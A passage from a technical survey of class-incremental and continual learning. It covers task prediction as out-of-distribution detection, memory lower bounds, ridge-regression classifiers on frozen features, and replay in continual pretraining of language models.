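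Knowing the class frequencies barely helps. If A were three times as common as C in the test data, answering A whenever u = 0 would be right for three quarters of those inputs but wrong for every C, so the class-balanced error would still be 50%.

A learner can instead store p(x|y) for each class, which here is one point per class. Given the input (0, 1), it compares the input with the four stored points and answers C, even though A and C never appeared together. It scores 100% because it recorded v in task 1, when v was the same for every item and looked useless. But real images have a great many such features, and the data from task 1 don't show which of them will matter later. Storing class descriptions also doesn't help if the network has already discarded v, because A and C then have the same description.

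Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, illustrate the problem with classes that differ by colour within a task and by shape across tasks. To measure how much the problem lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100, they trained two networks with replay. One used a loss over all classes so far, and the other used a separate loss for each task, so its features never had to separate classes from different tasks. They then retrained only the output layer of each network, over all classes, on a balanced buffer. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

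| Tasks | Stored images per class | Loss over all classes | Separate loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 19.1 | 20.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 40.6 | 34.8 |
| 10 | all | 66.8 | 56.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 34.2 | 26.8 |
| 20 | all | 67.0 | 51.8 |

With all the data available, training only within tasks lowered accuracy by about 10 points for ten tasks and 15 for twenty, where each task has only five classes and so requires fewer distinctions. These drops are much smaller than in the example with u and v. Features that separate ten kinds of object evidently help with many other distinctions. With five stored images per class, computing the loss over all classes did not help, presumably because so few images give little information about how old and new classes differ.

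### Cars and trucks

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia*, describe what may be the same failure in a real network. They pretrained a network on ImageNet and then trained it on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, with plain cross-entropy and no replay. The network's result for "car" was still 0.95 before the fifth task. That task introduced trucks, and the result fell to nearly 0 as the network labelled cars as trucks. (They call the number precision, but since the cars got the wrong label, it is probably the share of car images that the network labelled correctly.)

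They argue that the features that distinguished cars from the classes in the early tasks were never enough to distinguish them from trucks, which have similar shapes and backgrounds, and that the network had therefore not forgotten cars. They call it "myopia" when a model that trains on a few classes at a time learns only the few features that separate those classes.

They support this reading with two measurements. The first compares the softmax classifier with a nearest-class-mean classifier, which keeps a running average of each class's feature vectors and assigns an input to the class with the closest average. The nearest-class-mean classifier used the same features, but its performance degraded less and its errors were less biased towards the current task. The second measures how evenly a class's output weights are spread, by dividing the mean absolute weight by the largest. For example,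 four equal weights score 1, and four weights of which only one is non-zero score 1/4. This score fell as new tasks arrived, so the classifier relied on fewer features. Their plot follows class 0 of CIFAR-10, which is the airplane in the standard numbering, not the car.

None of this rules out ordinary forgetting. An absent class can lose most of its probability within ten training steps, so recency bias could produce an abrupt collapse like this one, although Wang and colleagues argue that forgetting should be gradual. The resemblance between cars and trucks is also consistent with forgetting, because recency bias from training on trucks should most hurt classes with overlapping features. Tamajo and colleagues cite several studies in which forgetting was worst when old and new data were moderately similar.

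The nearest-class-mean result counts against the strong form of the claim. Averaging the features would not have helped if they had lacked the information that separates cars from trucks. Wang and colleagues describe the features as separable at first and losing that separability over time, which is forgetting in the usual sense. The growing sparsity is ambiguous for a similar reason. It developed in the weights of an old class while the network trained on other classes, so something the network had already learned was changing.

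A narrower claim holds up better, that the features were adequate but the output weights used too few of them. Wang and colleagues tested a penalty on uneven weights, with a small buffer that the learner could use only once every 100 steps. Accuracy averaged over the run rose from 82.6% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.3% to 64.5% on CIFAR-100, but fell from 80.1% to 77.6% on CLEAR-100, a stream in which the inputs within classes change. Replay that concentrated on pairs of classes the model had confused helped more, with accuracy reaching 87.2% on CIFAR-10 and 71.9% on CIFAR-100. This fits the idea that the classes needed to appear together in training, though replay also repairs ordinary forgetting.

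### Separating the two explanations

Researchers could decide between these explanations with a linear probe, a new linear classifier trained on a network's frozen features to find out what information they contain. For cars and trucks, they would train one probe on the features from just before the fifth task and another on the features from just after it, using labelled images of both classes for each probe.

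| Probe before trucks arrive | Probe after | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Either | The features were never sufficient |
| Good | Poor | Training on trucks damaged the features |
| Good | Good | The fault is in the output layer |

In the last case, applying the constant shift that Deng and colleagues used would show how much of the error comes from recency bias. Any remaining errors would come from the direction of the output weights. A probe that does well shows only that the information exists, because it trains on both classes together, which the learner couldn't do.

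For pretrained networks, the evidence mostly points to the output layer as the source of the difficulty. *Learnability and Algorithm for Continual Learning* (Kim, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports 88.6% accuracy over all ten CIFAR-10 classes for a method that trains only a classifier on frozen features. The network had never trained on ImageNet classes resembling those in CIFAR. If its features could not separate cars from trucks at all, it would have needed about 98% accuracy on the other eight classes to reach that score. This evidence is indirect because Wang and colleagues used a different network.

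Lanzillotta and colleagues used probes on a larger scale to distinguish deep forgetting, a loss of separability in the features, from shallow forgetting, a loss of accuracy in the network's own predictions that a probe can recover. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting, even with very little replay, but shallow forgetting disappeared only when the learner replayed nearly all the old data. Their definition uses probes that are each evaluated on one old task, so it doesn't directly cover classes that never appear together, such as cars and trucks.

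Networks without pretraining can lose the features themselves. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* repeats an earlier experiment (2025) that trained a network on CIFAR-100 without replay. Probe accuracy on the fifth task soon fell back to its level before training on that task. Similarly, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that soon after a change of task, the average features of old classes looked like those of classes the network had never learned.

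Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, calls a feature "locally spurious" if it predicts the label within a task but not across the whole stream. Colour is an example when a task contains only red cars and white bikes. To rule out forgetting, he froze several pretrained networks, trained a separate linear classifier for each of five tasks, and froze each classifier once its task was over, so later training could not overwrite earlier learning. Accuracy was still far lower when the classifiers had to choose among all classes than when they chose within the right task.

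Part of that drop is unavoidable, because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two. To estimate this part, Lesort used a nearest-class-mean classifier on the same features, and its accuracy dropped much less. A classifier without biases or differences in weight length did about as badly as the ordinary one, so unequal scales were not the cause. These results are the clearest evidence that training within tasks can produce weight directions that fail to separate classes from different tasks, even when the features are good enough and nothing has been forgotten.

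Accuracy tables usually don't separate confusion among old classes from confusion between old and later ones. The standard measure of forgetting compares a task's accuracy now with its best earlier accuracy, although the model now has more classes to choose from. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues proposed a cumulative version, which lets the model choose only among the classes it had met by the earlier date. With 20 stored images per class and ten tasks, forgetting was 28.8 points by the standard measure and 0.4 by theirs, so the model could still separate the old classes from one another about as well as before. Because their measure excludes confusion with later classes, it doesn't show whether recency bias or missing features caused the rest of the 28.8-point drop.

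### Which task, then which class

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the problem into two factors. If every class belongs to exactly one task, the probability of class j in task k is

P(class j | x) = P(class j | x, task k) · P(task k | x).

The first factor is within-task prediction, which is all that task-incremental learning requires. The second is task prediction. A model can get both from a single softmax over all classes. The probability of a task is the sum of the probabilities of its classes, and dividing each class's probability by that sum gives its within-task probability.

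Cross-entropy turns the product into a sum. For the correct class,

total loss = within-task loss + task-prediction loss.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the within-task loss is at most ε and the task-prediction loss is at most δ, the total loss is at most ε + δ. They also prove that if the total loss is at most η, neither part exceeds η. Good within-task prediction and good task prediction are therefore each necessary, and together sufficient, for a low total loss.

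Suppose a photograph of a car gets these probabilities:

| | Within its task | Its task | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (task 1) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Truck (task 5) | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.833 |

The model answers "truck". Its total loss is 2.35, of which 0.05 comes from the choice within task 1 and 2.30 from the task prediction. Perfect within-task prediction would reduce the total only to 2.30, and the answer would still be wrong. Raising the probability of task 1 to 0.90 would reduce the total to 0.16 and correct the answer. In the example with u and v, the learner that keeps only u has a within-task loss of 0 and a task-prediction loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on every input.

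Class frequencies mainly affect the second factor, P(task k | x). By Bayes' rule, this factor is proportional to p(x | task k) times the frequency of task k, so a bias towards the latest task is an error in task prediction. The constant shift changes only this factor. But even with the right task frequencies, a model can't use x to tell two tasks apart if p(x | task k) is the same for both.

### Recognising inputs from other tasks

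Task prediction is closely related to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which means recognising inputs from outside a model's training distribution. Suppose each task has a detector that gives the probability that an input belongs to that task. For task 1's detector, images from every other task are out of distribution.

Kim and colleagues prove that good task prediction gives good detectors, and vice versa. The first direction is easy to show by using P(task k | x) as the detector for task k. If the correct task has probability 0.9, every other task has at most 0.1, so no detector does worse than the task prediction.

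For the other direction, divide each detector's output by the sum of all the outputs to get task probabilities. If the detector for task k has a loss of at most δₖ, it gives at least exp(−δₖ) to inputs from its own task and at most 1 − exp(−δₖ) to other inputs. For an input from task t, this leads to the bound

task-prediction loss ≤ exp(δₜ) · Σₖ (1 − exp(−δₖ)).

Adding the within-task loss ε gives a bound on the total loss. Suppose every detector assigns probability 0.95 to the correct answer, "mine" or "not mine". Before adding ε, the bound is (1/0.95) × 5 × 0.05, or about 0.26, with five tasks and about 1.05 with twenty. The actual worst case also becomes much worse, so detectors that are good enough for five tasks may not be good enough for twenty. With twenty tasks, the correct detector outputs 0.95 and the other nineteen output 0.05 each, which also adds up to 0.95, so the correct task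 ends up with a probability of only one half.

In the example with u and v, a detector for task 1 has to use the fact that v is always 0 there, but minimizing cross-entropy within the task doesn't require learning this. Kim and colleagues make the same point about real networks, where a feature that a task doesn't need may be the one that separates its inputs from those of other tasks.

Kim and colleagues' experiments show how much can depend on detecting unfamiliar input even when there is almost no forgetting. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, HAT, which uses masks to protect the neurons important to earlier tasks, reached 84.0% accuracy when told the task but only 41.1% when it had to choose among all classes. They then trained each task with CSI, a detection method that uses rotated images as examples of unfamiliar input, and accuracy rose to 92.0% with the task given and 63.3% without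 it. Any answer that is correct among all classes is also correct within the task, so HAT alone kept about 49% of its correct answers when it wasn't told the task, compared with about 69% with CSI. Neither system stored old images. DER++, which stored 2,000, reached 53.7% over all classes.

A detector that considers only its own task can also go wrong in principle. *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* (Lin, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Inputs from the detector's own task follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and inputs from all other tasks follow one with the same mean but standard deviation 0.1. The value 0 is more typical of the detector's task than the value 1. But 0 is ten times more likely under the other tasks than under its own, while 1 is almost impossible under the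 others. The detector should therefore use the ratio of the two densities, which by the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test between two known distributions.

General OOD detection can't compute this ratio, because the alternative includes everything else in the world. In class-incremental learning, the alternative includes only the other tasks seen so far, so a learner can estimate it from what it has kept, as Lin, Shao and colleagues do with stored images. A learner with a good p(x|y) for every class would already have both densities in the ratio.

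### What the theorems assume

Kim and colleagues (2022) assume that each input belongs to only one class and one task. Classes that return later are not a serious obstacle, because they are assigned to the task in which they first appeared. Ambiguous inputs are a bigger problem. If a blurred photograph could equally well show a car or a truck, the two factors still multiply correctly, but no model can bring the total loss near zero.

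The theorems describe a finished model and make no assumptions about how it was trained, so they apply to any class-incremental classifier, including one trained on a stream with blurred boundaries. For the same reason, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, they give no method for learning good task prediction from data that arrive one task at a time.

In their 2023 paper, Kim and colleagues ask whether such learning is possible, in the sense that some algorithm's expected loss approaches the best achievable as the number of examples grows. They first prove that learning each task well on its own does not imply learning the combined problem. For example, the learner that keeps only u does the first but not the second. They then prove that a learner that can both master each task and detect inputs from outside that task can also master the combined problem.

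The positive result needs strong assumptions. No input may occur in two tasks, learning a new task must not damage earlier ones, and the class of models must contain one with zero loss on the combined problem. OOD detection must also be learnable, which earlier work established only under certain conditions. With T equally large tasks, the error bound is T times the bound for a single task, so a bound of 0.01 per task becomes 0.1 for ten tasks. With unequal tasks, the factor depends on their order and is at least 100 if the first task has only 1% of the data. The proof assumes that the learner can train on each task at length, so it does not cover learners that receive a single stream with blurred boundaries.

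### Task prediction without stored images

Many systems train their detectors on stored images from other tasks. For example, in *Class Incremental Learning with Task-Specific Batch Normalization and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2024) give each task's classifier an extra "unknown" class, trained on images from the other tasks. For a new input, they choose the task whose classifier gives the lowest "unknown" probability. This requires a small buffer, and they note that similar tasks may still be hard to tell apart.

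Gupta, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer-free Class-Incremental Learning with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether the buffer is necessary. Their method, BUILD, trains each task's classifier only on that task's data and applies a detector afterwards. They compared it with MORE, which uses the same pretrained network but also trains each classifier to reject stored images from other tasks. The pretraining data excluded the ImageNet classes that resemble those in CIFAR. They tried 16 combinations of detector and scoring rule with each method. The table shows final accuracy in percent.

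| Stream | BUILD, best | MORE, best | BUILD, average | MORE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 73.5 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 69.0 | 69.9 | 63.5 | 44.7 |

At their best, the two methods perform similarly, and BUILD needed about half the training time. A simpler version of MORE, which skips the final retraining of old classifiers, reached 71.8% on the ten-task stream and 70.3% on the twenty-task one. The averages somewhat overstate BUILD's advantage, because MORE did extremely badly with one scoring rule it wasn't designed for. But BUILD's results also depended on the scoring rule, ranging from 57.0% to 73.5% on the ten-task stream. A learner would have to choose the rule without seeing the test results.

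BUILD stores no images, but its best scoring rule uses the mean and spread of each class's features. The rule combines the classifier's confidence with the input's distance from the nearest class mean, relative to the spread. Adding this distance to the ordinary softmax score raised accuracy from 62.9% to 71.5% on the ten-task stream but lowered it from 86.6% to 84.6% on CIFAR-10. Much of the benefit on the harder ten-task stream therefore came from a rough description of p(x|y), the same kind of knowledge that solves the example with u and v.

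Results without stored images are much lower for another method from the same year. *Rethinking Continual Learning with Progressive Neural Collapse* (2025) reports 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 when the task is given but 32.3% over all classes, and 68.1% against 24.4% on TinyImageNet. The method moves the classes towards evenly spaced directions in feature space and adds directions as new classes arrive. It beat most rival methods even when those had 200 stored images, but it gave more than 60% fewer correct answers when the task was not given.

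More recent work relies on larger pretrained models. *GR4CIL* (2026) builds on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, and reports better results than earlier replay-free methods on four benchmarks. Such comparisons need some care because the pretrained model may already have trained on the test classes. A model that learned about cars and trucks together before the stream began doesn't have to learn to tell them apart using tasks in which they never appear together. Kim and colleagues avoided CLIP and full ImageNet pretraining in their 2023 experiments for this reason. One method that had done very well with full ImageNet pretraining did much worse after they removed the overlapping classes.

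## What a learner must store from earlier tasks

Some of the learners described so far kept old images, and others kept only a mean and a spread for each class. Two theorems give lower bounds on how much a learner must store if later tasks can be anything. For a linear classifier on fixed features, however, two running sums can replace all the data from earlier tasks.

### Parameters that suit every task

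*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-HARD* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) defines continual learning broadly enough to cover almost any method. After each task, the learner updates its parameters θ and whatever else it carries forward, such as a replay buffer. For each task, a criterion determines which parameter values are acceptable, for example those that keep the average loss below a threshold. A learner avoids forgetting if its parameters after task t are acceptable for all tasks from 1 to t, which means they lie in the intersection of the t acceptable sets.

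Suppose a model with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and only zero error is acceptable. Task 1 consists of the input (1, 0) with target 1, so any parameters with θ₁ = 1 solve it. The learner settles on (1, 0). Task 2 consists of the input (1, 1) with target 3, so any parameters with θ₁ + θ₂ = 3 solve it. Only (1, 2) solves both tasks. Gradient descent on task 2 alone changes both parameters equally and ends at (2, 1), which gives 2 instead of 1 on task 1. A learner that had stored the condition θ₁ = 1 could have found (1, 2).

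Knoblauch and colleagues make this requirement precise with the term "perfect memory". They group parameters into equivalence sets, each containing parameters that no possible task can distinguish. A learner has perfect memory if it can reconstruct from its state at least one member of every equivalence set that is still acceptable. If future tasks can use any input, no two parameters in the example are equivalent, so after task 1 the learner must be able to reconstruct the whole line θ₁ = 1. If x₂ were 0 in every possible task, θ₂ would never matter, and the single point (1, 0) would be enough.

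Perfect memory doesn't always require keeping all the data. A thousand copies of the item in task 1 give the same condition as one copy, θ₁ = 1, and after task 2 only one point remains, which can be stored as two numbers. But in a large network, each new item may rule out a differently shaped region of parameters, and describing the remaining parameters could take about as much space as storing the data.

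Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every learner that never forgets has perfect memory. If the learner had lost track of an equivalence set, a later task could accept only parameters in that set. The proof assumes that the learner can recognise when no acceptable parameters remain, as well as find them when they exist. If there is only one parameter and each task accepts an interval of values, a learner can move the shortest distance into each new interval. This always lands in the overlap with the earlier intervals if there is one, so the learner needs to store only its current parameter, but it can't tell whether an overlap exists.

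According to the paper's other theorem, learning without forgetting is NP-hard if the acceptable sets can be arbitrary polytopes (shapes with flat sides). An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and no known algorithm solves one in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The paper's example is a linear model whose error on every item must be at most ε, so each item contributes two inequalities, y − ε ≤ θ·x ≤ y + ε. This example is weak support for the theorem, because a learner that stored the inequalities could use linear programming to find a point that satisfies them all, or show that there is none, in polynomial time. The claim is more plausible for neural networks, where the acceptable sets are much more irregular and fitting even one dataset can be NP-hard.

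Knoblauch and colleagues use the memory theorem to explain why replay had worked better in experiments than regularisation, which penalises changes to the old parameters. Choosing a penalty means making an assumption about the shape of the acceptable set. In the example, an equal penalty on both parameters would favour the wrong solution. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which estimates how important each parameter was to earlier tasks, would leave θ₂ free and find (1, 2). But if task 1 had used the input (1, 1), the task would have fixed only the sum θ₁ + θ₂, and separate importance values for each parameter can't represent that constraint.

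### Memory that grows with the number of tasks

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, count the bits. They consider a sequence of tasks with labels 0 and 1 and assume that a single rule from a known class of rules labels all of them correctly. The learner goes through the tasks once, draws as many items from each as it likes, and must end with a function whose error is at most ε on every task. They prove that for some classes of rules, k + 1 tasks require memory of the order of

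k·d·b/ε bits,

where b is the number of bits per item and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings the class of rules allows. Training a separate learner for each task would also need memory proportional to k, so in the worst case learning the tasks in sequence saves nothing.

The proof divides the learner's work among three people. Alice trains on the first k tasks and sends the learner's memory to Bob. Bob trains on the last task and sends the updated memory to Charlie, who uses it to label one test item. If the three can't succeed with short messages, no learner can succeed with a small memory.

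In the simplest version, with k = 100 and d = 10, Alice has ten numbers for each of her 100 tasks. Each number lies between 1 and 1,000 and has label 1. Bob has data for only one of these tasks, and Alice doesn't know which. For each of the task's ten positions, Bob has 500 numbers other than Alice's, all with label 0. Charlie receives one of these positions and a number that is equally likely to be Alice's or one of Bob's 500, and has to decide which.

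If Alice sends far fewer than 1,000 bits, her message contains almost no information about most of her 1,000 numbers, probably including the one Charlie will need. Bob must then describe his 500 numbers, which also takes about 1,000 bits. One of the two messages must therefore be at least on the order of k·d bits long. A more elaborate construction, which replaces the numbers with lines in a finite plane, adds the factor b.

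Charlie is necessary because the argument fails with two people. Alice could send a single rule that fits all her tasks, which takes roughly d·b bits however many tasks there are. Bob could then use his own labels for the items in his data and Alice's rule for everything else. The combined function makes no errors, but it contains all of Bob's data, so a learner with limited memory couldn't store it.

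Alice would need to send only a short message if she knew which task Bob's data concerned. She doesn't, just as the learner in the example with features u and v couldn't tell from task 1 that v would matter later.

Making several passes over the whole task sequence greatly reduces the memory needed. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes c passes and needs (k/ε)^(2/c)·d·b bits, ignoring smaller factors. With k = 100 tasks and an allowed error of ε = 10%, the first factor is 1,000 for two passes, 10 for six and about 2 for twenty. The algorithm is a form of boosting. Later passes give more weight to items that earlier rules got wrong, and the final answer is a vote among the rules. This vote usually falls outside the original class of rules. A learner whose final rule must belong to that class still needs memory roughly proportional to k, unless it makes many passes.

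A stream normally allows only one pass, but replay repeats part of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that their positive result favours replay over other approaches. The lower bound applies to specially constructed classes of rules, so it doesn't show that a sequence of ordinary image tasks needs this much memory.

### What a replay buffer preserves

Reservoir sampling, the rule for filling a buffer described earlier, keeps a uniform sample of the stream at every moment. Suppose that after N items, each one is in the buffer of M places with probability M/N. The next item enters with probability M/(N + 1) and replaces each stored item with probability 1/M. A stored item is therefore removed with probability 1/(N + 1) and survives with probability N/(N + 1). Its overall probability of being in the buffer becomes

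(M/N) × N/(N + 1) = M/(N + 1),

the same as for the new item. When the buffer first fills up, N equals M and every item is in it, so the claim holds from then on. None of these steps uses the order of the classes. The sample is uniform even if the stream presents one class at a time, whereas a buffer of the latest M items, which *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as typical in reinforcement learning, would contain only the most recent classes.

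Even a uniform sample can give imprecise estimates of class shares if the buffer is small. If a buffer holds 500 items from a stream with 100 equally frequent classes, it contains about five items per class. The estimated share of a class then has a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99/500), or 0.0044, almost half the true share of 0.01. A given class is missing from the buffer with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so there is a close to one-half chance that at least one of the 100 is missing. A class that makes up only 0.1% of the stream is missing about 61% of the time.

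Counters would give these class frequencies exactly, so the buffer is mainly useful for showing what the classes look like. The results of Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suggested that five images per class provide little information about that.

A fixed-size buffer also holds fewer items from each task as the stream goes on. The 500 places allow 50 items per task after ten tasks and five after a hundred. To keep 50 per task, the buffer would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks, as in the worst-case bound. Training with replay may still need the logit correction described earlier.

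### Two running sums instead of stored images

Suppose that a frozen network turns each input into a vector h of features, and the learner has to fit only a linear classifier. Let y be the label written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Ridge regression chooses the weights W that minimise

Σₙ ‖Wᵀhₙ − yₙ‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where λ > 0 penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

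Σₙ hₙ(hₙᵀW − yₙᵀ) + λW = 0,

and collecting the terms with W gives

W = (G + λI)⁻¹C, with G = Σₙ hₙhₙᵀ and C = Σₙ hₙyₙᵀ.

The solution depends on the data only through the sums G and C, so a learner can add each item's contribution to them and then discard the item. Since the order of addition doesn't matter, any order of the stream gives the same classifier, up to rounding, as ridge regression on all the data at once.

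In the two-parameter example, task 1 adds the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) to G and the vector (1, 0) to C. Task 2 adds the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) to G and the vector (3, 3) to C. When λ is negligible, the totals give the equations 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 4 and θ₁ + θ₂ = 3, whose solution is (1, 2). G also records how the features vary together, which one importance value per parameter does not.

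With 768 features, a common size for image networks, G contains 768² = 589,824 numbers. At four bytes each, they take up about 2.4 megabytes, compared with 1.5 megabytes for 500 uncompressed CIFAR images. Since G is symmetric, storing half of it is enough. C adds 768 numbers per class, or 76,800 for 100 classes. Column k of C is the sum of all feature vectors from class k, so if one feature is always 1, its entry in that column is the exact number of items in the class.

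The solution also separates classes that never appeared together. In the example with u and v, it classifies all four classes correctly once a constant feature is added, because the sums included v even while v was constant.

Several methods use these sums. Streaming linear discriminant analysis stores the mean feature vector of each class and a single covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that describes how features vary together within a class. It models each class as a Gaussian with its own mean and the shared covariance, which gives it an explicit estimate of p(x|y) in feature space.

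In *ACIL*, Zhuang, Weng and colleagues (2022) train a network on an initial set of classes, freeze it, and then update only the classifier. They store the inverse of G + λI and correct it directly after each batch. They prove that the resulting weights are identical to those from joint training, and in their experiments accuracy was almost the same whether the later classes arrived in 5 phases or 50. Items from new classes also change the weights of old classes, because each one counts as an example with label 0 for every old class. The inverse matrix scales these changes so that the old items keep their full influence. In a softmax classifier trained by gradient descent, new items also push down the scores of old classes, but this produces recency bias because nothing represents the old items.

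In *RanPAC*, McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) multiply the frozen features by a random matrix and apply a nonlinear function. This expands 768 features to 10,000 and lets the linear classifier use interactions between features. G then has 100 million entries, more than the network's 84 million parameters, but the learner needs G only during training. The table shows their final accuracy in percent when the classes arrived in ten tasks. CUB contains bird species, Cars contains car models, and ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

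| Dataset | Nearest class mean | Regression on original features | RanPAC | Joint training of the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CUB | 85.1 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.2 | 67.6 | 77.9 | 86.6 |
| Cars | 37.7 | 62.2 | 77.5 | 86.9 |

RanPAC stores no images, and on two of the datasets its accuracy is within two points of that from training the whole network on all the data at once, though it starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. It adapts a few extra parameters to the first task before freezing everything, so its result depends on which task comes first. Without this step, task order has no effect, but accuracy falls to 89.0% on CIFAR-100 and 66.0% on Cars.

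*An Impossibility Result for ETF Target Geometry* (2026) points out that ACIL and RanPAC compute the same kind of ridge solution and differ only in their features. *The Geometry Is the Memory* (2026) extends this calculation by dividing each class's contribution to the sums by the number of items in the class, so that every class counts equally. If all of a class's items arrive together, the learner can do this immediately. If classes return later, their counts change, and the learner must store a separate G for each class, which takes about 59 million numbers for 100 classes with 768 features.

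### Why the features must stay fixed

The sums describe old items as the network represented them at the time. If the network later changes so that every input's features go from h to Ah, a linear change with a known matrix A, the learner can convert the sums exactly, to AGAᵀ and AC. But further training of a deep network changes the features in ways that no single matrix describes. Computing the new G then requires the old images, which the learner has discarded. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (2026) presents this as a dilemma, since freezing the network limits what it can learn and updating it invalidates the stored history.

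*The Geometry Is the Memory* has a version of this problem. It collects each class's features with the small set of added parameters trained for that class's task, but combines several such sets at test time. Test images therefore go through a different feature map, so the paper warns that its regression, which is exact for the collected features, doesn't guarantee correct classification.

Matching joint training exactly therefore means matching the best ridge classifier on the chosen features. If the features don't distinguish two classes, neither G nor C can separate them. The gap of more than nine points between RanPAC and full training on Cars suggests how far accuracy can fall when the pretrained features fit the data poorly. McDonnell and colleagues say their method relies completely on a good general-purpose feature extractor and would probably work less well for networks trained from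 scratch.

The result doesn't contradict the worst-case theorems, because ridge regression solves an easier problem. In those theorems, the learner must perform acceptably on every task, whereas ridge regression minimises the total squared error, which can be low even if the model does badly on a few tasks. Squared errors, unlike most other losses, also combine into a total that is simple to store. Each is a quadratic function of the weights, and the sum of a million such quadratics is another quadratic with the same number of coefficients.

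Ridge regression can misclassify training items that another linear classifier would separate perfectly, whereas Chen and colleagues require their learner to misclassify at most a fraction ε of any task. Its memory use is also not entirely constant, since C grows with every new class. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) proves the same order-independence for its own method and notes that accuracy can still vary as the number of classes grows, for example from 20 to 50. The same features then have to separate more classes.

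### How much old text language models need

Developers of language models can usually keep their old data. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* stores it on disk and treats computation as the scarce resource. Developers then have to decide how much of each training batch should be old text. If they add old text without reducing the amount of new text, a 25% share of old text raises the computation per new token (a word or piece of a word) by a third, and a 50% share doubles it. If the training budget is fixed, old text replaces some of the new text instead.

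*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. Models with 3 billion parameters trained on the months in order. One replay rule gave all months so far equal shares of the training budget, so new text made up less than 1% of the last update. This approximates the cumulative mix, as uniform sampling from a complete archive would. The other rule always gave half of the budget to the current month and divided the rest equally among earlier months.

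The table shows the average loss per token compared with a model trained on all months together. Lower values are better. The continual models used 440 billion tokens in total. The last row shows a series of seven models, retrained from scratch about every two years, which used 1.16 trillion tokens.

| Training | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Equal share for every month | 0.001 | 0.044 |
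| Half for the current month | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half for the current month, with a learning rate that falls over the years | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining from scratch | −0.003 | 0.037 |

On older months, half replay with the falling learning rate performed roughly as well as retraining, and on current months it performed better, with 2.6 times less computation. Equal shares preserved performance on older months slightly better than constant half replay but included too little new text. EWC reduced the loss on older months only to 0.055, which fits the argument that regularisation assumes too much about what earlier data allow.

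More replay helped on some subjects but not others. On answers from a mathematics forum, equal shares lowered the excess loss for earlier periods from 0.048 without replay to −0.025. On the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016, equal shares raised it from −0.020 to 0.106, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. Li and colleagues also found that models retained facts from Wikipedia fairly well without replay, because later web pages often repeat them.

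Such repetition may explain why other models seem to need no deliberate replay. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using only web releases that came after each model's original data. Five of the six improved even on questions about earlier events. Only about 30–40% of the web addresses in these releases were new. The rest were repeat visits to known pages, which the researchers regard as implicit replay, but they did not run a comparison without this overlap.

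Some forgetting also doesn't show up in the averages. One 7-billion-parameter model went from wrong to right on 26.0% of the true-or-false questions about earlier events and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across all training settings, models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. The releases covered less than a year and a half, so the result doesn't show that repeated pages would be enough over the eleven years of *TiC-LM*.

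When old and new text overlap less, moderate amounts of replay help. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, models learned English, French and German one after another. Adding 25% replay was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but raising replay from 25% to 50% was not. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that even 10% replay preserved a substantial amount of earlier knowledge. Replaying the same amount of text reduced forgetting more when the text covered more facts.

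Which old items a model replays can matter more than their share of each batch. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) trained models on recent changes to Wikipedia and tested them on old and new facts. Their scheduled replay brings an item back sooner if the model predicts its text poorly. Both replay methods set aside 20% of each batch for old text. The table shows accuracy on old facts in percent.

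| Model | Before the update | No replay | Random replay | Scheduled replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 54.3 | 11.7 | 25.2 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 50.2 | 43.0 | 46.2 | 51.6 |

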